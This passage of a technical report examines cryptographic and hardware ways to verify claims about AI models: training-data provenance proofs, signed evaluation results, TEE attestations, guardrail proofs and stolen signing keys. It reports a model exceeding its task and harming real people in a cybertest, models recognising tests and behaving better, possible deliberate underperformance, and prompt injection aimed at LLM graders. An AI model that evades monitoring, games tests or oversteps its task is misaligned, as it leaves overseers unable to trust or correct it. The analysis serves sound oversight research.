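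The subtraction check is weak because the developer commits publicly to W₀ and ΔW but not to W, so setting W to their sum always satisfies it. The link to the question is also weak. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can compute the hash, and the proof doesn't show that the model with weights W produced the answer. The developer could send the question to a different model and attach the proof to that model's answer.

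An inner product with a random vector works as a fingerprint of ΔW, since two different weight changes almost never give the same B. It could therefore show that the developer is using the same ΔW as before, but not how the developer arrived at it, so the pseudorandom vectors don't provide the binding they are supposed to. The vectors also don't depend on the records, because the developer derives them from random numbers it chose when it made the commitments. Deriving them from the hospital's Merkle root wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone can calculate the inner product of a forum-trained ΔW with a vector derived from that root.

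Namazi and colleagues address this kind of cheating with a property they call "dataset exposure binding". Under this property, a valid proof implies that the authorised data influenced the model, so a developer can't claim to have used that data while using something else. Their main theorem lists the property alongside soundness and zero knowledge, though they treat it as part of soundness.

But the paper's soundness experiment is much narrower. The cheating developer may request signatures on metadata, and it wins only if the verifier accepts a proof containing a signature on metadata that the authority never signed. The developer who trained on forum posts has a real signature on real metadata, so its proof doesn't count as a forgery. The argument for the theorem covers four ways to cheat: unsigned metadata, a wrong inner product, a wrong subtraction and a wrong hash. Training on other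 data isn't one of them, and the paper has no separate experiment for dataset exposure binding, so the theorem wouldn't prove the central claim even if it were correct.

The proof then shows only that the developer holds a certificate from the hospital. This can be useful, for example, to a regulator who wants to know whether the developer had permission to use such data. The signature check is enough for that purpose, so the developer can leave the weights out of the proof.

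### The reported timings

Namazi and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on 800 examples from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long-form answers. The prover ran on a MacBook Air. With eight layers and one dataset, proving took 0.84 seconds and checking took 0.43 seconds.

The other results are harder to interpret. One table varies the number of layers and another varies the number of datasets, and their timings are identical to a hundredth of a millisecond:

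| Layers, with one dataset | Datasets, with eight layers | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 843.06 ms | 427.64 ms |
| 16 | 2 | 1,128.70 ms | 727.44 ms |
| 32 | 3 | 1,450.20 ms | 1,055.40 ms |

The first row describes the same setup in both tables, so its figures should agree. The other rows describe different experiments, and at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. A third table, which compares ZKPROV with other systems, gives 122 seconds for proving and 1.5 seconds for checking, with no explanation of the difference.

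The circuit also seems too small. For each dataset, the second table lists 800,000 parameters (about 0.01% of the model) and roughly 10,000 equations, but an inner product over 800,000 hidden weights needs about 800,000 multiplications. Either the 10,000 equations describe a single step that the prover repeats many times, or the circuit doesn't check the whole inner product.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, gives newer figures for what is evidently the same system. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it takes less than 3.3 seconds in total, with proving and checking each taking less than 1.8 seconds. Sharma also notes that the system doesn't verify individual training steps. That explains much of its speed, since three passes through 800 examples in batches of 8 take 300 steps, and the prover does no work for any of them.

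### Connecting the data to the model

To prove that a model learned from the hospital's data, the developer would have to show that it knows metadata m, a signature s, a dataset D and weights W such that:

1. Verify(pk, m, s) = 1.
2. The root in m is the root of a tree containing exactly the records in D.
3. W = Train(W₀, D, H), where H is the training recipe, including the learning rate and the random seed.
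4. The hash of W is the published model digest.

ZKPROV proves the first condition. A proof of training covers the third condition for a dataset the developer has committed to, but it doesn't show where that dataset came from. In Sharma's example, a financial technology company trains on records stolen from a bank. The company can commit to the stolen records and produce a valid proof of training.

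People who work on proofs of training know about this limit. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) assume that the committed dataset is already authenticated, as they say earlier papers also do, and exclude forged datasets from their threat model. They suggest relying on outside authentication or trusted sources. The hospital's signature could provide that authentication, while the proof of training would show that the model was trained on the signed data.

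Namazi and colleagues themselves suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen, a proof-of-training system for neural networks, to show that the training ran correctly. This would work if both proofs concerned the same dataset, as the second condition requires. But Kaizen's proof would then establish the connection between the data and the weights, so ZKPROV's inner products would be unnecessary.

The verifier must also know or restrict the recipe H. With a learning rate of zero, a developer can follow the training procedure on every hospital record in D without changing the model's weights, so the model learns nothing from them. ZKPROV's description of H mentions settings acceptable to regulators, but its protocol lets the developer choose the settings.

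Proving time is the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues estimate that a step-by-step proof of training for VGG-11, a small image model, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. In separate work, Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove only that the final weights are close to an optimum for the committed data. This is most convincing when there is only one optimum, as in some simple regression models. A large neural network has many sets of weights that fit the same data well, and a model trained on additional data could be near one of them.

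Using an auditor who watched the training run as a second issuer would reduce the computation needed. The auditor could sign a record containing the root of the dataset that the training program read and the digest of the resulting model. The developer would then prove that the hospital and the auditor signed the same root. The auditor's signed statement would replace the second and third conditions, and the proof would require no more computation than the proofs about chip-hours.

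### The Delft protocol

Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology combines a proof of training with a check on whose records the developer used. It starts from a dispute in which a bank suspects that a company trained a credit-scoring model on the bank's customer data. The bank could breach European privacy law by showing the data to an auditor.

Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records on a public ledger that shows the date. The company publishes a commitment to its training set and submits a proof after training. The auditor uses the proof and the two commitments to check that every training step was correct and to learn which training records are also in the bank's dataset, without seeing the contents of any record. The date matters because a bank that could commit later might copy the company's records into its own dataset and then accuse the company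 of theft.

The overlap check uses zero-knowledge sets, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian invented. Whoever commits to a set can later prove that an item is or isn't in it without revealing anything else about the set, including its size. The set is stored in a tree with 128 levels, in which every possible item has its own place. A tree with 2^128 places is too large to write out, so the bank puts a special commitment at the top of each empty branch, which it can extend later if someone asks about an item there. Every proof follows one path of 128 levels, so all proofs are about the same length however many customers the bank has.

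Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit-card customers, with up to 256 records and 23 features. At the largest size, one training step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and its proof was about 80 kB. The overlap check added 20 kB and 4.5 milliseconds per record. In trials with different mixtures of bank records and other records, the auditor identified every bank record and raised no false alarms.

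The models were linear and logistic regressions, which are far simpler than a language model. Even so, Sharma found and corrected a serious bug while adapting the method. The check for linear regression didn't confirm that the errors used in training were the differences between the model's predictions and the committed labels. Since the errors determine how the weights change, a developer could have made them up to get a different model from the one the data would produce.

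The protocol also doesn't ensure that the proof of training and the overlap check use the same data. The proof of training reads the data by column, with one commitment for each feature, such as income or age. The overlap check reads it by row, with one commitment for each customer. A company could commit to the stolen records in the columns, train on them, and fill the rows with harmless records that the bank has never seen, and both checks would pass. Sharma explicitly assumes that the columns and rows match, and makes closing this gap the top priority for future work.

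The problem resembles ZKPROV's, in that two valid proofs concern different data, but it looks much easier to solve. Suppose the table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). A verifier could choose random weights after the developer has committed, say 5 and 1 for the rows and 2 and 3 for the columns, and ask for the weighted total in both orders:

- By column: 2 × (5 × 1 + 1 × 3) + 3 × (5 × 2 + 1 × 4) = 58
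- By row: 5 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) + 1 × (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) = 58

If the second row commitment contained (3, 5) instead, the total by row would be 61. With weights chosen from a field of about 2^255 numbers, two different tables would almost never give the same total. Sharma instead suggests committing once to a polynomial with one variable for the row and another for the column, so that both checks use the same commitment.

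### "Only licensed data" and "not that data"

For these two claims, a complete proof of training has an advantage over compute records, which a developer can leave out. If the developer leaves a training example out of the committed dataset, repeating the training without it would normally produce different weights, and the proof would fail. The committed dataset must therefore be all the data the model was trained on between W₀ and W.

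The proof doesn't cover the data used to train the base model, W₀. Namazi and colleagues say that regulated users need assurance that a model was trained solely on authorised data, and offer ZKPROV to provide it. But their test model started as Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained on trillions of tokens that no hospital approved. Even a perfect proof about the 800 medical examples would not cover those tokens. To prove that a model was trained only on certain data, or never on certain data, a developer must start from random weights or have an equally complete proof for the base model. Neither is needed to prove that the developer used particular data.

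To prove that it used only licensed data, the developer also has to match every training record to a licence. If it trains on whole datasets, it can build its own Merkle tree from the roots the licensors signed, and check one signature per licensor. Most developers filter, deduplicate and reformat their data before training, which changes the records and therefore the roots. They would have to prove those steps too, or ask the licensors to sign the processed version.

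The signed licence should name the developer, the version of the dataset, the permitted uses and the dates. Even then, it doesn't prove that the licensor had the right to license the data. A trustworthy source is often good evidence, though, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues observe about websites in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). For most text collected from the web, no owner has signed anything.

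Signing tools for some of this already exist. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how to attach signed credentials to training data, software and finished models. Signing both a dataset and a model does not show that the model was trained on that dataset, so someone still has to vouch for the connection.

Claims that a developer did not use certain data matter most when somebody objects to its use. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and someone who exercises that right may want evidence that a retrained model no longer depends on their record. The Delft protocol could provide this by showing that the record isn't in the new training set. Sharma points out that watermarks can't, because they only give evidence that data was used, and failing to find an owner's mark in a model doesn't show that the data was left out.

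Testing the finished model isn't a good substitute either. In a membership inference attack, a tester guesses whether a record was in the training data based on how confidently the model handles it. Sharma reports that one well-known attack reached a median precision of 94% on models from a Google service. But some later methods did no better than chance when the researchers drew training and non-training records from the same source. An outsider also usually can't measure how often such a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a record, because that requires training a second model without the record.

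The overlap check finds only exact matches. If a company changes the income in a stolen customer record from 40,000 to 40,001, the record gets a different key and the auditor won't find it in the bank's dataset. Text is even easier to alter. A pirated novel with different line breaks counts as a different record, and so does a summary of it written by another model. A developer could train on paraphrases of every file on a publisher's list and still truthfully prove that none of those files was in its training set. The publisher can add common variants to its list, but it can't anticipate every one.

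Exact matching also weakens confidentiality. The bank and the company must each calculate the same key from the same record, so neither can add a secret salt. Anyone who can guess all of a customer's details can therefore calculate the key and look for it among the company's published commitments.

Finally, the size of the proofs and the time needed to check them grow with the number of records. At Sharma's rates, a training set of a billion documents would need 20 terabytes of overlap proofs and about 52 days of checking on one machine. An auditor could divide the checking between many machines, or could check a random sample of records if a small amount of forbidden data were tolerable. A sample isn't enough to verify that the developer used no forbidden data at all, because it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden record among a billion.

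## Claims about evaluation results

An outside evaluator has more direct contact with the finished model than a data-centre operator or a data owner does, because it questions the model and reads the answers. In the example with the Californian regulator, the developer wants to prove that its model scored below 20 on the biological weapons test without revealing its exact score of 11 out of 100.

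### From test to proof

The evaluator first has to establish which model it is testing. If it has the weights, it can hash them to get the model digest. If it can reach the model only through the developer's online interface, it has to copy a digest that the developer supplies. The record should show whether the evaluator computed the digest or copied it.

The evaluator then runs the test and signs a record with the digest, a hash of the test questions, the number of trials, the number of failures and the conditions of the test. A failure is a trial in which the model does what the regulator is worried about, such as giving a correct answer to a dangerous question. The developer keeps the record, publishes the digest, and later proves that it knows a record S and a signature σ such that:

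1. σ is an approved evaluator's valid signature on S.
2. The digest in S is the published one.
3. The evaluator used an approved test under approved conditions.
4. The counts in S meet the regulator's limit.

The conditions of an evaluation can matter as much as the counts it produces. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. A signed record containing only the rate, 21%, would omit both these conditions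 and the real-world effects.

### Counts as well as scores

The regulator needs the number of trials and failures, because a failure rate of 0% is stronger evidence after 300 trials than after 20. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without a failure. If no failures occur in 300 trials, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 20 trials without a failure, it can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below 14%.

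The same is true of the biological weapons test. If the 100 questions are a fair sample of the subject, 11 correct answers support a true rate below about 18%, which is under the limit of 20%. With 2 correct answers out of 20, the true rate could be as high as 28%, even though the observed score of 10% is slightly lower.

The circuit doesn't have to calculate any powers. The regulator can work out in advance how many failures are compatible with a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence:

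| Minimum number of trials | Failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 299 | 0 |
| 473 | 1 |
| 628 | 2 |

The circuit then only compares whole numbers, and the regulator learns neither the number of trials nor the number of failures.

The evaluator must choose the number of trials before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails once in 299 trials could ask the evaluator to continue to 473, and then to 628 if there is another failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing at 299 trials, but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stopping points. The record should therefore include both the planned and actual numbers of trials.

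The calculation also assumes independent trials, but asking three questions a hundred times each reveals little about other questions. And the result is an average over the evaluator's questions, whereas someone who wants to misuse the model will look for wording that works and keep using it.

### A machine as the issuer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can also sign the result in place of the evaluator. A TEE is an area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. Even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read the TEE's memory or change the program inside. The hardware signs an attestation that contains a hash of the program and any data the program adds, such as a test score.

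Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol with three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer sends it in encrypted form to a TEE that shrinks it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is known as quantisation. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions to show that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE creates a key pair and includes the public key in an attestation. The developer uses this key to send the weights and the auditor uses it to send the test program and questions, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs it together with the hashes of the model, program and questions. The attestation goes into a public log.
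3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the one in the log. With every answer, the user receives an attestation that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer.

Keeping the questions from the developer stops it from training on them. Releasing only one overall result makes it hard for a malicious test program to leak the weights.

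The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared the TEE with an ordinary processor and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits:

| Setup | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
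|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the TEE's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of GPUs. The first ratio matches the table, but 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

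A small test of 300 answers, each 200 tokens long, would still cost only about $3.50, though it would take nine hours. The bigger problem was that the TEE couldn't use a GPU, which rules out large models and long tasks.

Newer hardware removes much of this problem. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined an Intel TEE with an Nvidia H100, which has its own protected mode. A general-knowledge test of Llama-3.1-8B took about 8 minutes, and measuring and signing everything added 2.5% to the running time compared with the same machine already in protected mode. The 2.5% therefore excludes the overhead of the protection itself.

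The overhead rose to 11% when the questions stayed on disk. A developer who controls the disk could swap questions after the TEE has hashed the file, so the TEE has to hash each question again when reading it. The prototype also assumes that the model fits on a single GPU with 94 GB of memory, which is far too small for the largest models.

With a TEE, the regulator trusts the hardware manufacturer instead of relying on the evaluator to report the result honestly. It also has to assume that nobody has extracted the signing key, and it has to trust the test program. In Attestable Audits, only the auditor and the regulator can read that program, so everyone else has to trust that the regulator checked it.

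*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design in which a funding agency uses a language model to help score proposals, and a TEE signs the hashes of the proposal, the model and the scoring rules along with the output. An applicant can use this attestation to confirm that the agency used the declared model and rules, but not that the score was fair or correct.

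Bicakci also considers applicants who hide instructions to the model in their proposals, such as "assign maximum score" in white text. Safety tests have the same weakness if a language model marks the answers. The tested model could include instructions to the marker in its answers, and the TEE would sign the resulting score.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A TEE can also confirm that a safeguard was running when a model answered a particular user. One such safeguard is a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's answers and actions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips or alters it through negligence or malice.

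In this system, the TEE starts a public program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware records the program's hash. The developer then loads its private agent into the program, which controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's hash together with a hash of the question and answer. The user can check all of this without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on AWS with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The larger machine that the TEE required cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though only 19 cents an hour. When they altered the guardrail, the attestation or the answer, the user's check detected the change every time.

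Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise the result as "proof-of-safety". One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the attestation is just as valid for the 46% that the guardrail missed. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test answers on its own copy until it finds harmful ones that get through. The hardware doesn't measure the private agent, which could exploit a bug in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend accepting only agents made of prompts, with no code of their own, and requiring guardrails that the research community considers best practice.

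### Putting an attestation inside a zero-knowledge proof

A hardware attestation already hides most of what went into a computation, because it includes the weights and questions only as hashes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, treats attestations as zero-knowledge proofs that depend on hardware instead of mathematics. If the test program outputs only "below 20", wrapping the attestation in a cryptographic proof would hide little more about the test.

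Wrapping an attestation in a zero-knowledge proof adds privacy when the attestation shows something the regulator doesn't need to know. In Attestable Audits, it shows the exact score and the model's hash. The developer could instead prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid attestation from an approved test program and that the score in it is below 20. It could also prove that this attestation and one from the server that answers users contain the same model hash, without revealing the hash, so rivals couldn't count its model updates. But if the original attestation is in a public log, anyone can look up the score there, so the TEE would have to log a salted hash of the attestation instead.

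The developer may also want to hide which machine ran the test, since the machine's identity could reveal the developer's cloud provider. Intel's early TEEs could hide it with a scheme called EPID, which resembles the direct anonymous attestation used in security chips. According to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel meant EPID mainly for people's own computers.

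Other projects use zero-knowledge proofs only to reduce the computation needed to check attestations. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes one for Ethereum. Ethereum charges for each step of computation, and checking an Intel attestation requires processing certificates and signatures that it handles badly. The project does the checking elsewhere and gives Ethereum a short proof that it succeeded. Checking this proof takes about 250,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computation. Making the proof took 8 hours on a 64-core processor. The proof does not hide the attestation's output from the program on Ethereum.

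A regulator has no reason to wrap an attestation in a zero-knowledge proof. In tests by Jin and colleagues, an ordinary computer checked an attestation in 5 milliseconds. Unless some information must stay confidential, the wrapper only adds another piece of software that may contain bugs.

### The tested model and the deployed model

A correct and validly signed result can still mislead. A more complete signed statement can reveal that the developer deployed a different model or left out bad results. It helps less when the test was too weak, and no signature can show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect signs of a test.

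Developers now release new versions faster than evaluators test them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic couldn't use a signed result for Mythos 5 in a proof about Mythos 5.1, because the result would contain a different digest.

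This protection works only if the published digest belongs to the model that users get. Imamura describes how to check this for a private model. The developer runs the model on a server whose software is public. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the digest in its own attestation, and the verifier compares this digest with the one in the test result. Imamura's prototype covers only the audit of a short Python program, but the user step in Attestable Audits works on the same principle. Both checks cover only the servers that the verifier contacts, so the developer could run another model for its own staff or for selected customers.

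The weights are also only part of the system. The same model can behave very differently with other instructions, access to tools, or a filter on its answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that come with released models. This makes sense if the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for somebody who got around those safeguards. But a developer could also have a model tested with a strict filter and then sell access without it. The evaluator should therefore sign a hash of the whole configuration, and the server should attest to the same hash.

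Quantisation creates a similar gap. The preparation step in Attestable Audits proves that the quantised model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's general-knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model. A similar drop on a test of a dangerous capability would make the deployed model look safer than it is.

### Results the developer leaves out

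Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If a model fails 1% of the time, a single test of 300 trials has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the developer pays for 20 such tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no failures, and the signature on that one is valid.

An evaluator can prevent this by signing the total number of tests it has run on the model. A TEE can't easily do so. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, every audit starts in a fresh TEE with no memory of earlier audits. The TEE could instead log the model's digest after loading the weights and before sending the first question. If the developer then abandons or hides a test, the log will contain an entry without a result, which the regulator can ask about.

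The evaluator or the log has to count all of a developer's tests, not just the tests for each digest. Otherwise, a developer could make 20 copies of the model, change one unimportant weight in each, and have every copy tested once. The copies would behave almost identically but have different digests, and the developer could deploy the one with the best result.

Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require instead of accepting whatever a developer presents. A regulator could name the evaluator, the test and the number of trials in advance, and treat a missing result as a failure. It should also make sure the developer can't prevent publication. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment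 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

### Tests that are too weak

A test shows what a model did with a particular set of prompts and tools. A model that fails to solve a problem might have solved it with a better prompt, so a capability test gives only a minimum for what the model can do. A developer who wants to prove that a score is below 20 needs a maximum.

Schnabl and colleagues report that the 4-bit model in the TEE scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, or 57.4% when answers that the marking program couldn't read were left out. They also cite a published Llama score of 66.7%, from a test that showed the model five worked examples before each question. An evaluator could truthfully sign the 51.4% score, and a regulator with a limit of 60% wouldn't learn that a few examples might have taken the model above it.

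The record can describe how hard the evaluator tried: the number of attempts at each task, the tools it provided, the hours that experts spent on prompts, and whether it fine-tuned the model to stop it from refusing. The regulator can then set minimum requirements for each. These requirements would exclude careless tests, but somebody could still find a better method later, which is one reason to give test results a short expiry date.

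A model could also underperform on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives as one of its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. UK AISI has found that the most capable models often consider that they might be in one. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.

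In the worst case, this would undo most of the statistical evidence from a clean test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, and it suspects a test in 96% of 300 trials. Only the other 12 trials show how it behaves when it believes it is unobserved. Twelve trials without a failure support a failure rate below 22%, whereas 300 would support a rate below 1%.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, though. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the test transcripts, the tools linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this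 awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Experts can disagree about why a newer model behaves better even when they have studied the same incident. When AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's attack on real people, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested.

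Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. If the model suspected a test, a signed record of failures is therefore still informative, but one without failures is much weaker evidence.

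An evaluator can improve the record by counting the trials in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, so that the regulator can apply its limit to the remaining trials. The evaluator can also make its tests more like ordinary use. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and an outside evaluator may not have the access it needs to look for signs of this inside the model. The evaluator can sign only a statement about how the model behaved during tests.

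## When the issuer lies, errs or loses its key

The security argument for these proofs relies on signatures being practically impossible to forge, which is true only for people who don't have the operator's private key, sk. Anyone who has it can write a record m that meets the regulator's condition P, compute s = Sign(sk, m) and run the ordinary proving software. Then Verify(pk, m, s) = 1 and P(m) = 1, so the claim being proved is true.

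With the toy RSA key whose public numbers are 33 and 3, forging a signature takes little work once the secret number is stolen. Without the key, a developer needed a bug in the circuit to fake a signature on a record with hash 5. A thief who knows the secret number 7 computes 5^7 = 78,125 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. The operator would have produced the same signature, and it passes the check because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Auditing the circuit wouldn't reveal the forgery, because the circuit works correctly.

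A stricter predicate doesn't help much against a stolen key either. If the regulator demands a closed scope, a recent issue date or a particular method of measurement, the thief fills in those fields to match. A condition can stop the thief only if it requires something they can't produce with that key alone, such as another issuer's signature or an entry in a public log.

### Five kinds of false record

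A false record can come about in several ways, and they leave different evidence behind:

| What happened | Who knows the record is false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the issuer's key | The thief, and the developer if it ordered the record | The issuer's own books, which don't contain the record |
| The issuer lied | The issuer | Its invoices, meter readings and electricity bills |
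| The issuer and the developer colluded | Both | Evidence that neither controls, such as an inspector's count of the chips |
| The developer signed through an affiliate | The developer | The same evidence, once somebody has traced who owns the affiliate |
| The issuer made an honest mistake | Nobody at first | A second measurement |

An issuer can lie without the developer's help. An evaluator that charges per test might sign results for tests it never ran, and the developer could then prove a false claim without knowing it. If the issuer and developer collude, the lie is harder to detect because they can make their books agree. A developer doesn't need an accomplice if it signs through an affiliate, for example by registering a key in the name of a subsidiary that runs its data centres. Its self-reporting then looks like outside evidence.

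Honest mistakes don't cancel out, because the developer has a reason to report only some of them. If a meter reads too high in two records out of 100 and too low in another two, the developer will complain about the high readings, which raise its bill and bring it closer to the legal threshold. It has no reason to complain about the low ones. Once the high readings are corrected, all the remaining errors understate the compute.

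### Stolen keys

In May 2023 a hacking group associated with the Chinese government began reading the email of senior American officials. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. It got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

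The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded each access to a mailbox, and an alert it had written flagged unusual activity in those records. Microsoft then took ten days to work out that somebody was signing tokens with its key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Board reported nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

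The date of a key theft would matter a great deal to an AI regulator. If an operator knows its key was stolen on 1 June, the regulator can keep relying on the proofs it received before then. Microsoft had created its key in 2016, so a regulator that relied on such a key and didn't know when it was stolen would have had to doubt seven years of proofs.

Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware is good practice, but it prevents only copying, not misuse. Certificate authorities, which sign the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, are the closest existing equivalent to the issuers in this scheme. One of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, kept its keys in such a device in a physically secure room, but in 2011 an intruder took over the servers that controlled what the device signed. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the official investigation, found that the intruder had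 compromised all eight servers and issued at least 531 rogue certificates. One of these certificates, for Google, was used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar had detected the breach on 19 July 2011, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the problem. The Google certificate wasn't among them and became public only on 28 August. Fox-IT couldn't complete the list of forgeries because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were on the same servers. The intruder could also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from those authorities, even the genuine ones. Software makers blacklisted them all and DigiNotar went bankrupt, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

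### Keys taken from processors

When a developer owns its data centre, the most promising issuer is the hardware. It signs an attestation with a key that the hardware's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In September and October 2025, two groups of attacks showed that an owner can read it. Both required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000.

In the first attack, WireTap, researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel's SGX, one of the main kinds of TEE. They told The Hacker News (2025) that this "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The second, TEE.fail, affected newer Intel and AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's service rated as fully trusted. With such a key they could sign any report. They also passed Nvidia's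 attestation for protected GPUs while running the work without protection, partly by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the problem in existing chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that the company released fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack, which it also called out of scope. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

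Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The manufacturers can answer that they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operator guards the building. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it fails for an AI developer attesting to its own training run, because the developer owns the building, employs the guards and is the party the regulator wants to check. The attestation designs for AI models have the same limit. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for instance, also put physical attacks out of scope.

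Anyone who steals one attestation key can forge any number of reports. If the regulator accepts a report from any genuine processor, a developer doesn't have to attack the 12,000 chips in its cluster, because it could extract a key from a single second-hand server. The manufacturer could forge reports without attacking a chip, because it knows each chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

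In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained the root attestation secret of an older AMD server chip, the EPYC Milan, using only software and no physical access. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack first has to exploit a vulnerability that was already public.

### What zero knowledge makes worse

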